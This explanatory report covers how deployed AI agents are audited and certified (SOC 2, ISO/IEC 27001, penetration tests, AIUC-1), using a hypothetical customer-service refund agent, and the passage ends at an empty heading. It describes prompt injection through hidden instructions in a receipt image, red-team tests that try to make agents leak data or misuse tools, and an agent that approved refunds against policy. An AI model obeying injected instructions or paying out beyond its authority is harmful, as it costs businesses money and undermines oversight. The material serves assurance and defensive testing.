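# Independent audits and evaluation records for deployed AI agents

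## What it means to audit a deployed AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. An audit of a deployed agent examines whether it meets criteria set beforehand while working with real customers, money or data. The auditor is independent of the company being audited and reports to people who cannot check the agent themselves. Most of the vocabulary for these audits comes from product safety, accounting and information security, and some of it doesn't fit agents well.

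Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle its customer-service email. The agent reads a shopper's complaint, looks up the order, checks the claim against the returns policy and, if the claim is valid, issues a refund. It can refund up to $500 on its own, and a staff member decides on larger refunds.

Agents of this kind already exist, and some have gone wrong. Suja Viswesan, a cybersecurity executive at IBM, described a customer-service agent that approved refunds against the refund policy, according to the news site Digital Today. In the same article, Noe Ramos of the software firm Agiloft said that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale. For example, a refund agent that overpays by $40 on one claim in fifty would not crash, and overpaid customers have little reason to report it.

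### Who relies on the refund agent

The shop relies on it most directly, because the shop can see the emails and payouts but not how the underlying model will treat a request that nobody has sent yet. The best survey of what outsiders can learn about such products is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025, using public information and correspondence with the companies. The index describes an agent built on a business platform as a joint product that neither side can fully see, because the platform company cannot anticipate every use and the business using the platform cannot inspect the model.

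Shoppers see less, because when the agent refuses a claim, the shopper gets an email and may not know that software wrote it. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling users by default that they are dealing with an AI. Business platforms generally leave that disclosure to their business customers.

An insurer asked to cover the shop's losses has to price a risk with almost no claims history. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new and poorly characterised. A consumer regulator is likely to hear of the refund agent through complaints, which arrive after the harm and only from people who noticed it.

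### Developer, vendor and deployer

An agent is usually the work of more than one company. The developer trains the model, the vendor builds the agent as a product and sells it, and the deployer puts it into use. One company can fill two or all three of these roles, but most agents in the Index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models that another company trained.

| | What it controls in the refund agent | What it cannot readily see |
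|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training and general behaviour | The shop's returns policy and its shoppers' emails |
| Vendor | The prompt templates, the links to the order and payment systems, the optional safeguards | How the model was trained, and how each shop fills in the templates |
| Deployer (the shop) | The policy text, the $500 limit, the rule on when staff must approve | The model's inner workings and the vendor's own tests |

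HubSpot's Breeze agents, one of the case studies in the Index, follow this pattern. Breeze runs only on OpenAI's models and selects the model automatically. HubSpot supplies the platform, and the business customer fills in a prompt template and decides whether actions need approval. Approval is on by default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when a record changes, can work in the background without it.

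When such an agent makes a mistake, each company can blame another. Morgan Lewis' *AI Concierge Services* (2026), a law firm's note on travel bots, gives the example of a wrong hotel booking in which the hotel blames stale data from the booking platform, the platform blames the AI vendor, and the vendor blames the customer's configuration or an ambiguous prompt. The same dispute could arise over the refund agent. If it pays $480 for a coat returned two months late, the cause could be a misread order date, a policy text that omitted the deadline, or a model that approved the refund because of a persuasive email.

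When an agent causes a loss, contracts tend to favor the supplier over the business that bought it. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) explains that suppliers typically provide agent software "as is" and disclaim responsibility for its accuracy and fitness for purpose. The buyer may then bear the whole loss even if it configured everything correctly. Buyers can change these terms through hard bargaining, but a small business has little leverage.

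Consumer law supports the same conclusion. According to the UK Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for its agent's actions as it is for an employee's, even if another firm designed or provided the agent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* recounts a similar result in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal case. The airline's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement fare within 90 days after his flight. When he did, the airline refused, and the tribunal held it liable for the wrong information. Unlike that chatbot, which only gave advice, the refund agent moves money.

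The shop carries much of the liability but knows the least about the model. It could demand better contract terms or test the agent itself, but many shops have neither the leverage to negotiate nor the skill to test. Paying for an outside audit is one way to get the information they lack.

### First-party, second-party and third-party checks

A check's value to an outsider depends partly on who performs it. The standard terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), by ISO and IEC, the two international bodies that publish most technical standards. A first-party check is done by the organisation that provides the thing being checked, as when the vendor tests the refund agent before release. The check is still first-party if the vendor hires a consultant to run the tests under its control.

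A second-party check comes from somebody with a user's interest in the product. The shop does one when it tries out the agent before signing the contract. ISO/IEC also place consumer regulators in this class, because these regulators represent users. A third-party check comes from somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. A testing firm that examines the refund agent but neither sells nor uses it would qualify.

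Whether a check is first-party or second-party depends on what is being examined. In an audit of whether the vendor's product works, the shop is the second party. But if the audit is about whether the shop runs its agent properly, the shop's weekly review of refunds is a first-party check, and shoppers or a consumer group are the second party.

Writers on AI disagree about whether an auditor paid by the auditee counts as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) has the strictest definition. It reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contract at all, and classes contractors hired by the developer, including the big accounting firms, as second parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls the hired outsider an "external" auditor and uses "third party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits that the auditee did not hire. *Outsider Oversight*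 (2022) gives the conventional meaning, an ostensibly independent party engaged specifically to conduct the audit and typically working to established standards, but notes that some people would not call an auditor "external" if the auditee pays it. The conventional meaning is close to ISO/IEC's and is the one buyers will usually see, so the vendor probably paid for any "third-party audit" mentioned on its website.

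The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) described third-party providers as a relatively small part of the country's AI assurance market. It counted over 524 companies in that market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024.

### Evaluation, audit, attestation and certification

An evaluation measures how an agent behaves. A tester might send the refund agent 1,000 invented emails, 200 of them asking for refunds that the policy forbids, and find that the agent pays out on six of the 200. That result does not establish whether six is too many. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction for laboratory tests, which produce information about whether a product meets requirements. Stating that the product meets them is a separate step.

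An audit is a systematic, documented comparison of evidence with requirements. The auditor of the refund agent could use the tester's result, and would also look at the payment ledger for the past six months, the current settings, and the record of who last changed the $500 limit. Brundage and colleagues use the term "verification" for confirming one specific claim. An example would be checking the vendor's statement that the limit is set in the payment system, so that no email can get the agent to exceed it.

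Carnahan and Phelps explain that, in ISO vocabulary, an attestation is a statement, issued after a review and a decision, that something has met specified requirements. The vendor can issue one about its own product, called a "supplier's declaration of conformity", which suits cases where a failure would do little harm or where penalties and recalls work well. Accountants use the word more narrowly, for an engagement in which the auditor gives an opinion on claims made by the auditee's management. A SOC 2 report, the document on security controls that software buyers commonly request, comes from this kind of engagement. For the refund agent, management might claim that the company paid no refund above $500 without staff approval between January and June, and the auditor would give an opinion on that claim.

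Certification is attestation by an independent body. The refund agent's vendor would receive a certificate for a stated standard, usually with an expiry date. In accreditation, another body examines whether the certifier is competent and impartial. None of these documents is a warranty. Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces a note to the ISO/IEC definition stating that an attestation does not by itself provide contractual or other legal guarantees, so a shop that loses money on a certified agent has to rely on its contract for any remedy.

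The AI literature uses "audit" more loosely than this. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and calls the combination of technical and process checks "assurance", partly because "audit" suggests punishment after a failure.

### What every audit needs

An audit needs criteria, evidence, an independent judge and a reader who acts on the result. This list condenses one from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, which lists five elements of an assurance engagement: three separate parties, a subject suited to examination, appropriate criteria, enough evidence of the right kind, and a written report.

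"The agent treats customers fairly" is a poor criterion, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether the refund agent meets it. The Competition and Markets Authority comes closer to a usable criterion in its worked example of a refund agent. It tells businesses to check that decisions reflect the nature of each request and any differences in time limits or amounts due, including longer return periods that the shop has promised in its own terms. Criteria also have to cover the risk that the audit is meant to address. Carnahan and Phelps point out that meeting a safety standard for a coffee pot's cord doesn't prove the pot is safe if the standard leaves out the heating element. A standard for how the refund agent stores personal data has the same weakness if the concern is wrong payouts.

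To reconstruct 50 past refunds, an auditor needs a record of what the agent read, which tools it used and what it paid. Staufer and colleagues found detailed action traces for 10 of the 30 agents. For many business agents, they could not tell from public information whether anyone can monitor individual runs. Without such a record, the auditor can still test the agent as it is today but can conclude little about its past behavior.

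The auditor has to be independent because people inside a company work under its deadlines. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on developers' internal safety teams to narrow a review or sign off early so that a product ships on time. A vendor's staff face similar pressure when they have promised the refund agent to a large retailer by Monday.

The reader is the element of an audit that people most easily forget. ICAEW's *The five elements* explains that, under the international framework for assurance engagements, a report must have at least one intended user other than the party responsible for the subject matter. A report that only the vendor reads may improve the product, but it gives nobody else a reason to trust the product. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that an effective external audit must also reach a definite outcome, such as pass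 or fail, so that others can act on it. For example, a shop could decline to buy the refund agent, or an insurer could raise the premium. However, a bare pass doesn't show whether the agent passed narrowly or easily.

### Product, management system or developer

Two auditors can both report truthfully on a refund agent after examining different things. One may have audited the product, checking whether this version of the agent pays valid claims and refuses invalid ones. The other may have audited the vendor's management system, the policies and procedures by which a company runs some part of its business. ISO 27001, the best-known security standard for management systems, concerns how an organisation manages information security. An auditor of the management system would ask whether the vendor has a procedure for approving changes to the agent's prompt and whether staff follow it, though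 staff can follow the procedure and still approve a bad prompt.

Product certifiers and management-system certifiers work under separate international rules, ISO/IEC 17065 and ISO/IEC 17021-1, but buyers tend to see both kinds of certification as badges on the same web page. Agent vendors document compliance more often than safety testing. Of the 30 agents in the Index, only 5 had no documented compliance standard such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, while 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing. HubSpot's Breeze has a SOC 2 report and went through a penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break in, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test. Their counts cover only public information, so some vendors may have run good tests and kept them private, though this makes little difference to a buyer who cannot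 see the tests.

Even in a product audit, the auditor has to decide which version of the product to examine. The vendor sells one refund agent to hundreds of shops, and each shop connects its own order system, writes its own policy and sets its own limit. An agent's behaviour depends on which tools it can use and how much it may do without approval. For this reason, Staufer and colleagues want evaluations to cover the tools in use, and they warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance. An audit of the vendor's standard version is good evidence about a shop's version only as far as the two match.

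Third, an audit can cover the developer's safety practices, as Brundage and colleagues propose. They want auditors with deep access to non-public information to examine the companies that train the most capable models, including how those companies guard their models, use them internally and make safety decisions. They expressly exclude firms that only deploy or integrate other companies' systems, so the shop with the refund agent falls outside their scheme. They start with developers because one improvement to a model reaches every product built on it.

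The levels still depend on each other. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for judging a whole system or organisation by a part examined on its own. A shop makes this error if it takes a well-audited model as proof that its refunds are correct. They also argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if the model it builds on has been audited too. An auditor can establish that the refund agent handled last month's emails correctly without knowing anything about the developer. It is much harder to establish, from the shop's side alone, that the agent will still do so next month, after the developer has updated the model.

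## How SOC 2 reports and security certificates are produced

If the shop asks the refund agent's vendor for independent evidence, the vendor will probably send a SOC 2 report, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or the summary of a penetration test. Software buyers have relied on these documents for years, and Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier* predicts that accountants' evaluations of AI systems will resemble SOC engagements, whether they are called audits, evaluations or examinations.

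### The SOC 2 examination

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the rules for System and Organization Controls (SOC) reports, and licensed CPA firms issue them. According to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility*, SOC reports date from 2011 and cover controls over customer data at service organisations, such as cloud providers and payroll processors. The refund agent's vendor is a service organisation because shops give it their customers' emails and orders.

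The vendor's management first describes the software, infrastructure, staff, procedures and data behind the service, and the main commitments it has made to customers. This system description sets the boundary of the examination. According to AICPA's summary of its *2017 Trust Services Criteria* (2023), the criteria can apply to an entire company or only to a subsidiary or division. A vendor with six products can therefore get a report on one of them. The shop should check that the description includes the refund agent, since the report may cover an older help-desk product instead.

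Management then chooses among the five categories of the Trust Services Criteria, the AICPA's requirements for SOC 2. Every examination includes security, according to the audit firm Tevora in *SOC 2 Updates* (2026), and a company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Processing integrity is the most relevant to wrong refunds, because it covers whether a system's processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. It is optional, and the other categories don't make up for its absence. The availability criteria, for example, do not assess processing accuracy, according to Control Institute's *Availability Criteria (A1)*. A vendor that chooses security alone can therefore receive a spotless report that doesn't cover whether its agent pays the right people.

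For each criterion, management lists the controls it relies on. One criterion, for instance, requires a company to authorise, test and approve changes to its software. The AICPA does not define the controls that satisfy it (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). The refund agent's vendor might decide that a second engineer must approve every change to the agent's prompt, while a competitor might rely on an automatic block.

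Under each criterion, the AICPA also lists "points of focus", features that a good set of controls often has. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) presents them as an aid, because applying the criteria to a real company takes judgement. A company's controls need not address every point, according to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*. The company and its auditor must decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion itself.

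Management also signs a statement, called an assertion, that its description is accurate and its controls meet the chosen criteria. The auditor then gathers evidence by inspecting documents, watching staff at work, repeating some procedures and asking questions. Staff answers alone are not enough to show that a control worked.

Suppose the vendor changed the agent's prompt 140 times between January and June. The auditor gets the full list of changes, picks 25, and looks for a second engineer's approval dated before each release. If two of the 25 have no approval, the report lists both as exceptions, next to the descriptions of the control and the test. Even if all 25 were approved before release, some of the other 115 might not have been.

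### Type 1, Type 2 and the auditor's opinion

Mondaq's *AI in SOC 2 Audits* explains that in a Type 1 examination the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed, and in a Type 2 examination also whether they operated effectively. A Type 1 report on the refund agent might establish that on 30 June the vendor had a sensible approval rule for prompt changes. Only a Type 2 report would contain the test of 25 changes, because Type 2 reports cover a period, commonly six to twelve months.

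Both types of report cover only the past. A shop that signs a contract in November based on a report for January to June has no audited evidence about the months since. Vendors often fill the gap with a "bridge letter", in which management states that nothing important has changed. The letter is a first-party statement, even though it usually arrives in the same folder as the auditor's report.

The auditor's opinion is unqualified if the description is fair and the controls meet the criteria in all material respects. In a qualified opinion, the auditor reaches the same conclusion except for a stated problem, such as the vendor's failure to remove former employees' access on time. An adverse opinion means the problems are so serious and widespread that readers shouldn't rely on the controls. An auditor who could not get enough evidence to judge disclaims an opinion.

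Exceptions do not automatically lead to a qualified opinion. The auditor might decide that the two unapproved prompt changes did not seriously weaken the overall control, or that another control covered the same risk. A careful buyer therefore reads the exceptions even when the opinion is clean. The same exceptions may matter more to a shop that lets the agent issue refunds than to one that only lets it draft replies.

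Control Institute's *Attestation Standards* points out that a SOC 2 examination produces an attestation report, not a certificate. Many vendors still advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified". The full report is not public, and vendors usually share it with customers and serious prospects under a confidentiality agreement, so a shopper whose claim an AI agent refused is unlikely to see it.

### Subcontractors and customers

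The refund agent runs on a cloud company's servers and uses a model that another company trained. If the vendor depends on such a subcontractor's controls to keep its own commitments, the description must address them by one of two methods. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's controls, which requires the subcontractor's cooperation. Under the more common carve-out method, the vendor names the service it uses and the kinds of controls it assumes the subcontractor has, and the auditor does not test those controls.

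Carving out a cloud company does little harm if the buyer can also read that company's own SOC 2 report. This works less well for the model, because its developer's SOC 2 report might cover how the developer protects customers' data and who can log in to its servers. The report probably wouldn't help a shop predict whether the model will accept a false story about a lost parcel.

The vendor also lists controls that its customers must operate themselves, known as complementary user entity controls. For the refund agent, these could include setting the $500 limit, restricting who can edit the returns policy, and reviewing a sample of payouts each week. The auditor assumes that customers operate these controls and doesn't check. A shop that never reads the list may therefore rely on the auditor's opinion without meeting its conditions.

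This division of work is reasonable for payroll software, where the customer has to enter the correct hours. For agents, it can shift much of the risk to the customer, because the customer's settings determine how much damage a bad decision can do. A vendor could make its examination easier by making the customer responsible for reviewing the agent's decisions.

### The ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

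EY, a large accounting firm, treats SOC reports and ISO certification as complementary in *How to build trust and confidence in technology through assurance reporting*. They come from different chains of organisations. ISO and IEC publish the 27001 standard but do not certify anyone. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, approves a certification body, which audits the vendor and issues the certificate.

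AI governance certification follows the same chain. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (2026) reports that Aprio, an advisory and accounting firm, gained accreditation to certify other organisations. Each client still has to pass Aprio's audit.

To get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the vendor first assesses its information-security risks and decides how to treat each one. It compares its choices with the 93 controls listed in the standard's 2022 edition and explains in a "statement of applicability" which it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The certification body reviews these documents in a first stage. In the second stage, it interviews staff and checks records to see whether the vendor does what the documents describe. The vendor must correct any major failure to meet the standard before it receives the certificate. The certificate normally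 lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit at least once a year.

The certificate is usually a page or two long and gives the company's name, the standard, the dates and a sentence on scope. It doesn't list the tests or the weaknesses the auditor found. But a vendor can show it to anyone, and an auditor returns for surveillance visits during the three years. A shop that wants more detail can ask for the statement of applicability, though some vendors refuse to share it.

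### The penetration test

Penetration testers attack the system instead of examining the controls around it. They first agree with the vendor on what they may attack, for how long and by what methods. They then look for weaknesses, try to exploit them, and write up each successful attack with its severity and the steps to reproduce it. After the vendor has made repairs, they often try the same attacks again.

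This kind of testing can expose a failure that an auditor of controls would miss. The vendor may have a written rule that no shop can see another shop's orders, and records showing that engineers reviewed the relevant code. But if a tester changes one number in a web address and sees another shop's orders, the system isn't enforcing the rule.

A test without serious findings is weaker evidence, because it shows only that these testers didn't find a way in with the time and access they had. Two testers with a week and no login may miss what a criminal with a customer account finds in a month. Buyers often receive only a summary letter, so they can't easily tell how hard the testers tried.

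| Document | What the shop can conclude | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 report | The vendor had suitably designed controls on a given date | Whether staff followed them |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | The controls worked during a stated period, apart from the listed exceptions | The months since, the carved-out subcontractors, and any risk outside the chosen categories |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | The vendor manages information security according to the standard, within the stated scope | Whether the product does its job, and which weaknesses the auditor found |
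| Penetration test report | The testers found certain weaknesses, or found none in the time they had | Weaknesses they missed, and anything the vendor has changed since |

### How well the comparison with software holds for agents

Much of the SOC 2 approach works well for AI agents. The refund agent has servers, databases, passwords and staff like any other software product, and a vendor that handles these carelessly will probably handle its agent carelessly too. A shop would be unwise to buy an agent from a company that cannot control who reads its customers' emails. The approach is harder to apply to the agent's decisions.

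Auditors often test an automated control only once, because if a payment system blocks a $501 refund today and nobody changes the program, it will block one tomorrow. This doesn't hold for an agent, because a language model's output is usually partly random, so the agent can handle the same email differently each time. An agent that pays 3% of the claims it should reject would pass a single test 97% of the time.

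In this respect the agent is more like a clerk than a program, and auditors have long sampled the work of clerks. But clerks in different shops tend to make different mistakes, whereas hundreds of shops may run copies of the same agent on the same model, so a story that fools one copy may fool most of them. The vendor can reduce the problem by putting hard limits in ordinary code, where a single test is informative, but some decisions, such as whether a photograph shows a torn sleeve, can't be made by a simple rule.

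Hostile input is an old problem in software. Programmers protect a database by keeping commands separate from data, and an auditor can check that they have done so. But a language model takes in the vendor's instructions and the shopper's email as one body of text, and nobody has a fully reliable way to stop it from following the wrong instructions. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads, for example as small print in an image of a receipt.

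Such an attacker needs no password, because the agent issues the refund with its own valid login. The access controls all work as designed, and the logs show an authorised account making an authorised payment. A penetration test suits this threat better than a review of controls, because testers can send the malicious receipts themselves. But if the shop later connects its agent to a loyalty-points system, attackers gain a new target that the earlier test did not cover.

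The Trust Services Criteria require a company to manage changes to its own system, but a vendor can fully meet this requirement while the model's developer replaces the model that the vendor's agent runs on. Cloud providers also update their services without asking customers. However, a database that still accepts the same commands after an update will generally return the same records, whereas a new model can handle some of the same emails differently.

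A vendor can regain control of part of this risk by staying on a fixed version of the model, if the developer allows it, and rerunning a set of test emails before moving to the next version. An auditor could then sample the model changes during the period and check that the vendor ran the tests before each one. This would not work as well for a product such as HubSpot's Breeze, which selects the model automatically, unless the vendor tested every model the product might select.

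The comparison is weakest when an agent does harm while every control operates as described. A company's payment system could block all unapproved refunds above $500, its engineers could approve every prompt change, and its former employees could lose access on their last day. Its agent could still refund $480 each for coats returned two months late. The auditor would find no exceptions, because none of the listed controls concerned return deadlines.

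Conventional software can also produce wrong results under good controls. A payroll program may have an error in its tax formula, for example, but someone can find it by reading the formula. The vendor cannot inspect the reasoning of the model behind the refund agent in the same way, so it has to examine the agent's decisions.

A SOC 2 examination can better address an agent's errors, such as wrong refunds, if the vendor includes processing integrity and makes a commitment precise enough to check, such as applying each shop's return deadline. The auditor would then expect controls for that commitment, such as a weekly comparison of payouts with order dates. The vendor's system description must also disclose incidents that caused a significant failure to meet commitments, so a large run of wrong refunds could appear there if somebody noticed it. Management still chooses the commitments, so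 the auditor has little to examine if few of them cover the agent's decisions.

### AI in the Trust Services Criteria

According to Tevora, the 2017 criteria were still in force as of August 2026, with points of focus that the AICPA revised in 2022. Colby explains that the revision did not change the criteria themselves. A SOC 2 examination today therefore covers the refund agent under general criteria, such as those on risk, access, changes and suppliers, which apply to any technology.

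Auditors have to work out what those criteria mean for AI. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, the outline of a training session for companies, lists matters to consider, including how management describes its AI, whether the audit team has the right skills, and how the company monitors risks such as bad data and unreliable models. It treats whether AI is relevant as a question for each examination. A vendor that uses AI only to summarise internal meetings might reasonably leave it out, but the refund agent's vendor could not, because the AI is the service it sells.

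In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft of new SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that new points of focus cover AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), training data, the disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. The draft goes further than the 2022 revision because it also reorganises the criteria, removes some and adds requirements in areas that need more attention.

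The AICPA is accepting comments on its draft criteria until 15 January 2027. If it approves them, they will apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027, although companies may adopt them earlier. A shop could therefore still receive reports under the 2017 criteria well into 2028, and the vendor may have changed models several times by then.

The draft's AI topics match the difficulties with agents fairly closely. Prompt manipulation covers the malicious receipt, and model monitoring could cover both varying behaviour and a developer's updates. But the AI topics that Umesh lists are points of focus, and under the current guidance a company need not address each one. If that remains so, two vendors could both receive unqualified opinions even if one tested its agent against thousands of malicious emails and the other did much less. The current points of focus also describe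 features of good controls without setting an acceptable error rate, so new ones in the same style would not set a limit on wrong refunds.

Points of focus are optional, but they can still change what companies do. When the AICPA revised only the points of focus and related guidance in 2022, EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria* (2022) warned service organisations that they might have to change their controls and disclosures. An auditor who sees prompt manipulation on the AICPA's list will find it harder to accept a refund agent's controls without asking about that risk.

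The AICPA is also revising the separate criteria for the system description, according to *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). This may matter as much to buyers of agents as the new points of focus, because they would look in the description for the model's name, the agent's tools and the decisions the agent can make alone. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a separate certification for AI systems and agents.

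## Certification schemes written for AI agents

The AICPA's partner in the new certification, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. To get an AIUC-1 certificate, a vendor must pass a review of its policies and controls, and its agent must pass simulated attacks. AIUC is a start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents. It launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann (Goldman, 2025, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*). By September 2026 it had raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

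### What AIUC-1 requires

The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in six domains. Its text accompanies AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

| Domain | Example of a requirement | What it could mean for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Keep each customer's data apart from other customers' data | One shop's agent cannot read another shop's orders |
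| Security | Have outsiders test resistance to hostile input | Testers send receipts that contain hidden instructions |
| Safety | Define the agent's risks and grade their severity | The vendor lists refunds after the deadline as a risk |
| Reliability | Block tool calls beyond the agent's authority | The agent cannot pay more than its limit |
| Accountability | Name a person who approves each kind of change | A named engineer signs off a new model before release |
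| Society | Guard against use in cyberattacks or for weapons of mass destruction | The vendor files the model developer's own test results |

AIUC lists controls under each requirement and marks them as mandatory or supplemental. Its submission includes an example similar to the refund agent, in which an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The vendor has to provide the settings that restrict the agent to approved tools, the limits on its transactions, and the records of its tool calls. Human approval for sensitive actions is supplemental, so the shop's rule that a staff member decides on refunds above $500 goes beyond the mandatory controls. The standard requires a transaction limit but sets no maximum for it.

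Some whole requirements are optional too, such as flagging risky outputs for human review, letting users stop or redirect the agent, and running a quality-management system. All the parts of AIUC-1 that AIUC lists as supporting human oversight are optional or supplemental. Making them optional may suit an agent that only drafts replies, but a shop whose agent pays out money should ask which of these parts the vendor chose.

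AIUC-1 comes closer than a typical SOC 2 examination to covering the $480 refund for a coat that a shopper returned two months late. Its tool-call controls would not stop the refund, because the agent used an approved tool and stayed within its limit. But the vendor must also list the risks its agent poses, and outside testers must test the high-risk outputs on that list at least every three months. The testers should try to obtain late refunds if the vendor lists them as a high risk, but if it leaves them out, the agent could be certified without anyone testing whether it checks return dates. The requirements also don't set a maximum failure rate, so a buyer has to find out what counted as a pass.

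In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the testing behind the safety and society domains, where documents alone can satisfy a requirement. His warning applies most to the society domain, where the mandatory controls consist of test results from the model's developer, but in the safety domain the July release requires quarterly outside tests for harmful and out-of-scope outputs.

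### The audit, the tests and the renewals

An outside firm audits the vendor's operational controls. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes this as an assessment of governance, policies, processes and controls. The auditor must review production code, configuration and logs as well as policies, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm that performs these audits. For the refund agent, the auditor could read the code that enforces the $500 limit and check the logs to see whether it has blocked larger payments.

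AIUC runs the technical tests itself. They consist of thousands of hostile scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman (2026), the first audit firm AIUC authorised. The testers try to make the agent invent facts, leak data, misuse its tools, produce harmful content or obey hidden instructions.

The certificate lasts twelve months, but the vendor must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep it valid, according to Fin's *Evaluate AI Agent Security*, a buyer's guide from the maker of a customer-service agent. Zeltser recommends asking for the latest retest results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

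AIUC revises its standard every quarter, so it can respond to new attacks much faster than the AICPA, whose 2017 criteria are still in force. But two vendors certified six months apart may have met different requirements, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which release each auditor used.

A vendor can change its agent between retests. AIUC-1 requires a named person to approve a new model, a material change to the main prompt, or the addition or removal of a safeguard. The vendor must also test these changes internally before release. This covers model updates, which a SOC 2 examination can miss. But if the refund agent's vendor switches models the day after a retest, almost three months could pass before an outsider tests the new version. In its submission, AIUC recommends a stricter approach for banks, which is to reassess the affected risks and controls whenever the model, prompts,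 tools or permissions change.

### How UiPath got its certificate

UiPath, which sells office automation software, helped write AIUC-1 as a "founding technical contributor" and announced its own AIUC-1 certificate on 9 March 2026 (UiPath, 2026). Schellman, which audited UiPath, describes the usual certification steps in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026).

The process begins with setting the scope. Schellman says that a company with many agents typically starts with the riskiest, meaning those with the most freedom to act, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. According to IT Brief, UiPath's scope covered three products: Intelligent Extraction Processing, Agents and Autopilot.

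AIUC's staff then check the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards for gaps and work with the company to close them. The agents next undergo technical tests. UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* reports that its agents went through more than 2,000. Finally, the auditor compares the evidence with the standard and writes a report. According to Sensiba's *AIUC-1 Certification Services*, the report goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate.

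AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Schellman. A vendor can therefore get the certificate sooner than a SOC 2 Type 2 report, which commonly covers at least six months of operation.

UiPath's announcement describes the certification as "conducted by Schellman", so a reader could easily miss that AIUC runs the tests and makes the final decision. Readers also can't tell from the number of tests how many the agents failed at first or how serious the failures were. A customer would learn more from the audit report, which is about 100 pages long according to the podcast episode *AIUC-1*, whose guests came from AIUC and Schellman.

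The certificate covers UiPath's products, which each customer connects to its own systems. In its submission, AIUC asks the Financial Stability Board to state that a supplier's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has properly configured and controlled its use of the product. Similarly, if a shop builds a refund agent on a certified product and mistakenly gives it a $5,000 limit, the certificate remains valid but does not cover that limit.

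Intercom, whose agent Fin answers customer-service questions much as the refund agent does, also contributed to the standard and then gained a certificate. KPMG did the same for an internal platform that went through more than 900 tests (KPMG, 2026). In November 2026 BlackLine announced that it was the first certified agent platform for financial operations (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

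### The combined SOC 2 and AIUC-1 offering

In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC launched an offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the two organisations present it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents.

A SOC 2 examination covers the vendor's whole service, including who can log in, how engineers change the software and how the company responds to incidents. AIUC-1 covers the agent, including its tools, its limits and its behaviour under attack. A SOC 2 auditor should find out if a former employee of the refund agent's vendor can still log in and edit a shop's returns policy, while AIUC's testers should find out if a shopper can get a refund by hiding instructions in a receipt.

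The SOC 2 report and the AIUC-1 certificate both deal with changes to the agent's prompt, so the auditor may be able to use some of the same evidence for both. The SOC 2 report covers the past, whereas the AIUC-1 certificate is valid for the next twelve months if the agent passes its retests.

A vendor could complete both the SOC 2 examination and AIUC-1 certification without an auditor measuring how often its agent pays the wrong refund amount. To have this measured, the vendor would have to include processing integrity in the SOC 2 examination, with a commitment about correct refunds, or name wrong refunds as a high risk under AIUC-1.

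Zeltser notes that AIUC-1's status as a "standard" rests on AIUC's own authority, whereas the AICPA governs SOC 2 and outside bodies accredit the firms that certify companies to ISO standards. The partnership also gives AIUC-1 the support of the AICPA, an established professional body. But the AICPA is a partner in the offering, so its support is weaker evidence of quality than an outside review would be.

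### ISO/IEC 42001

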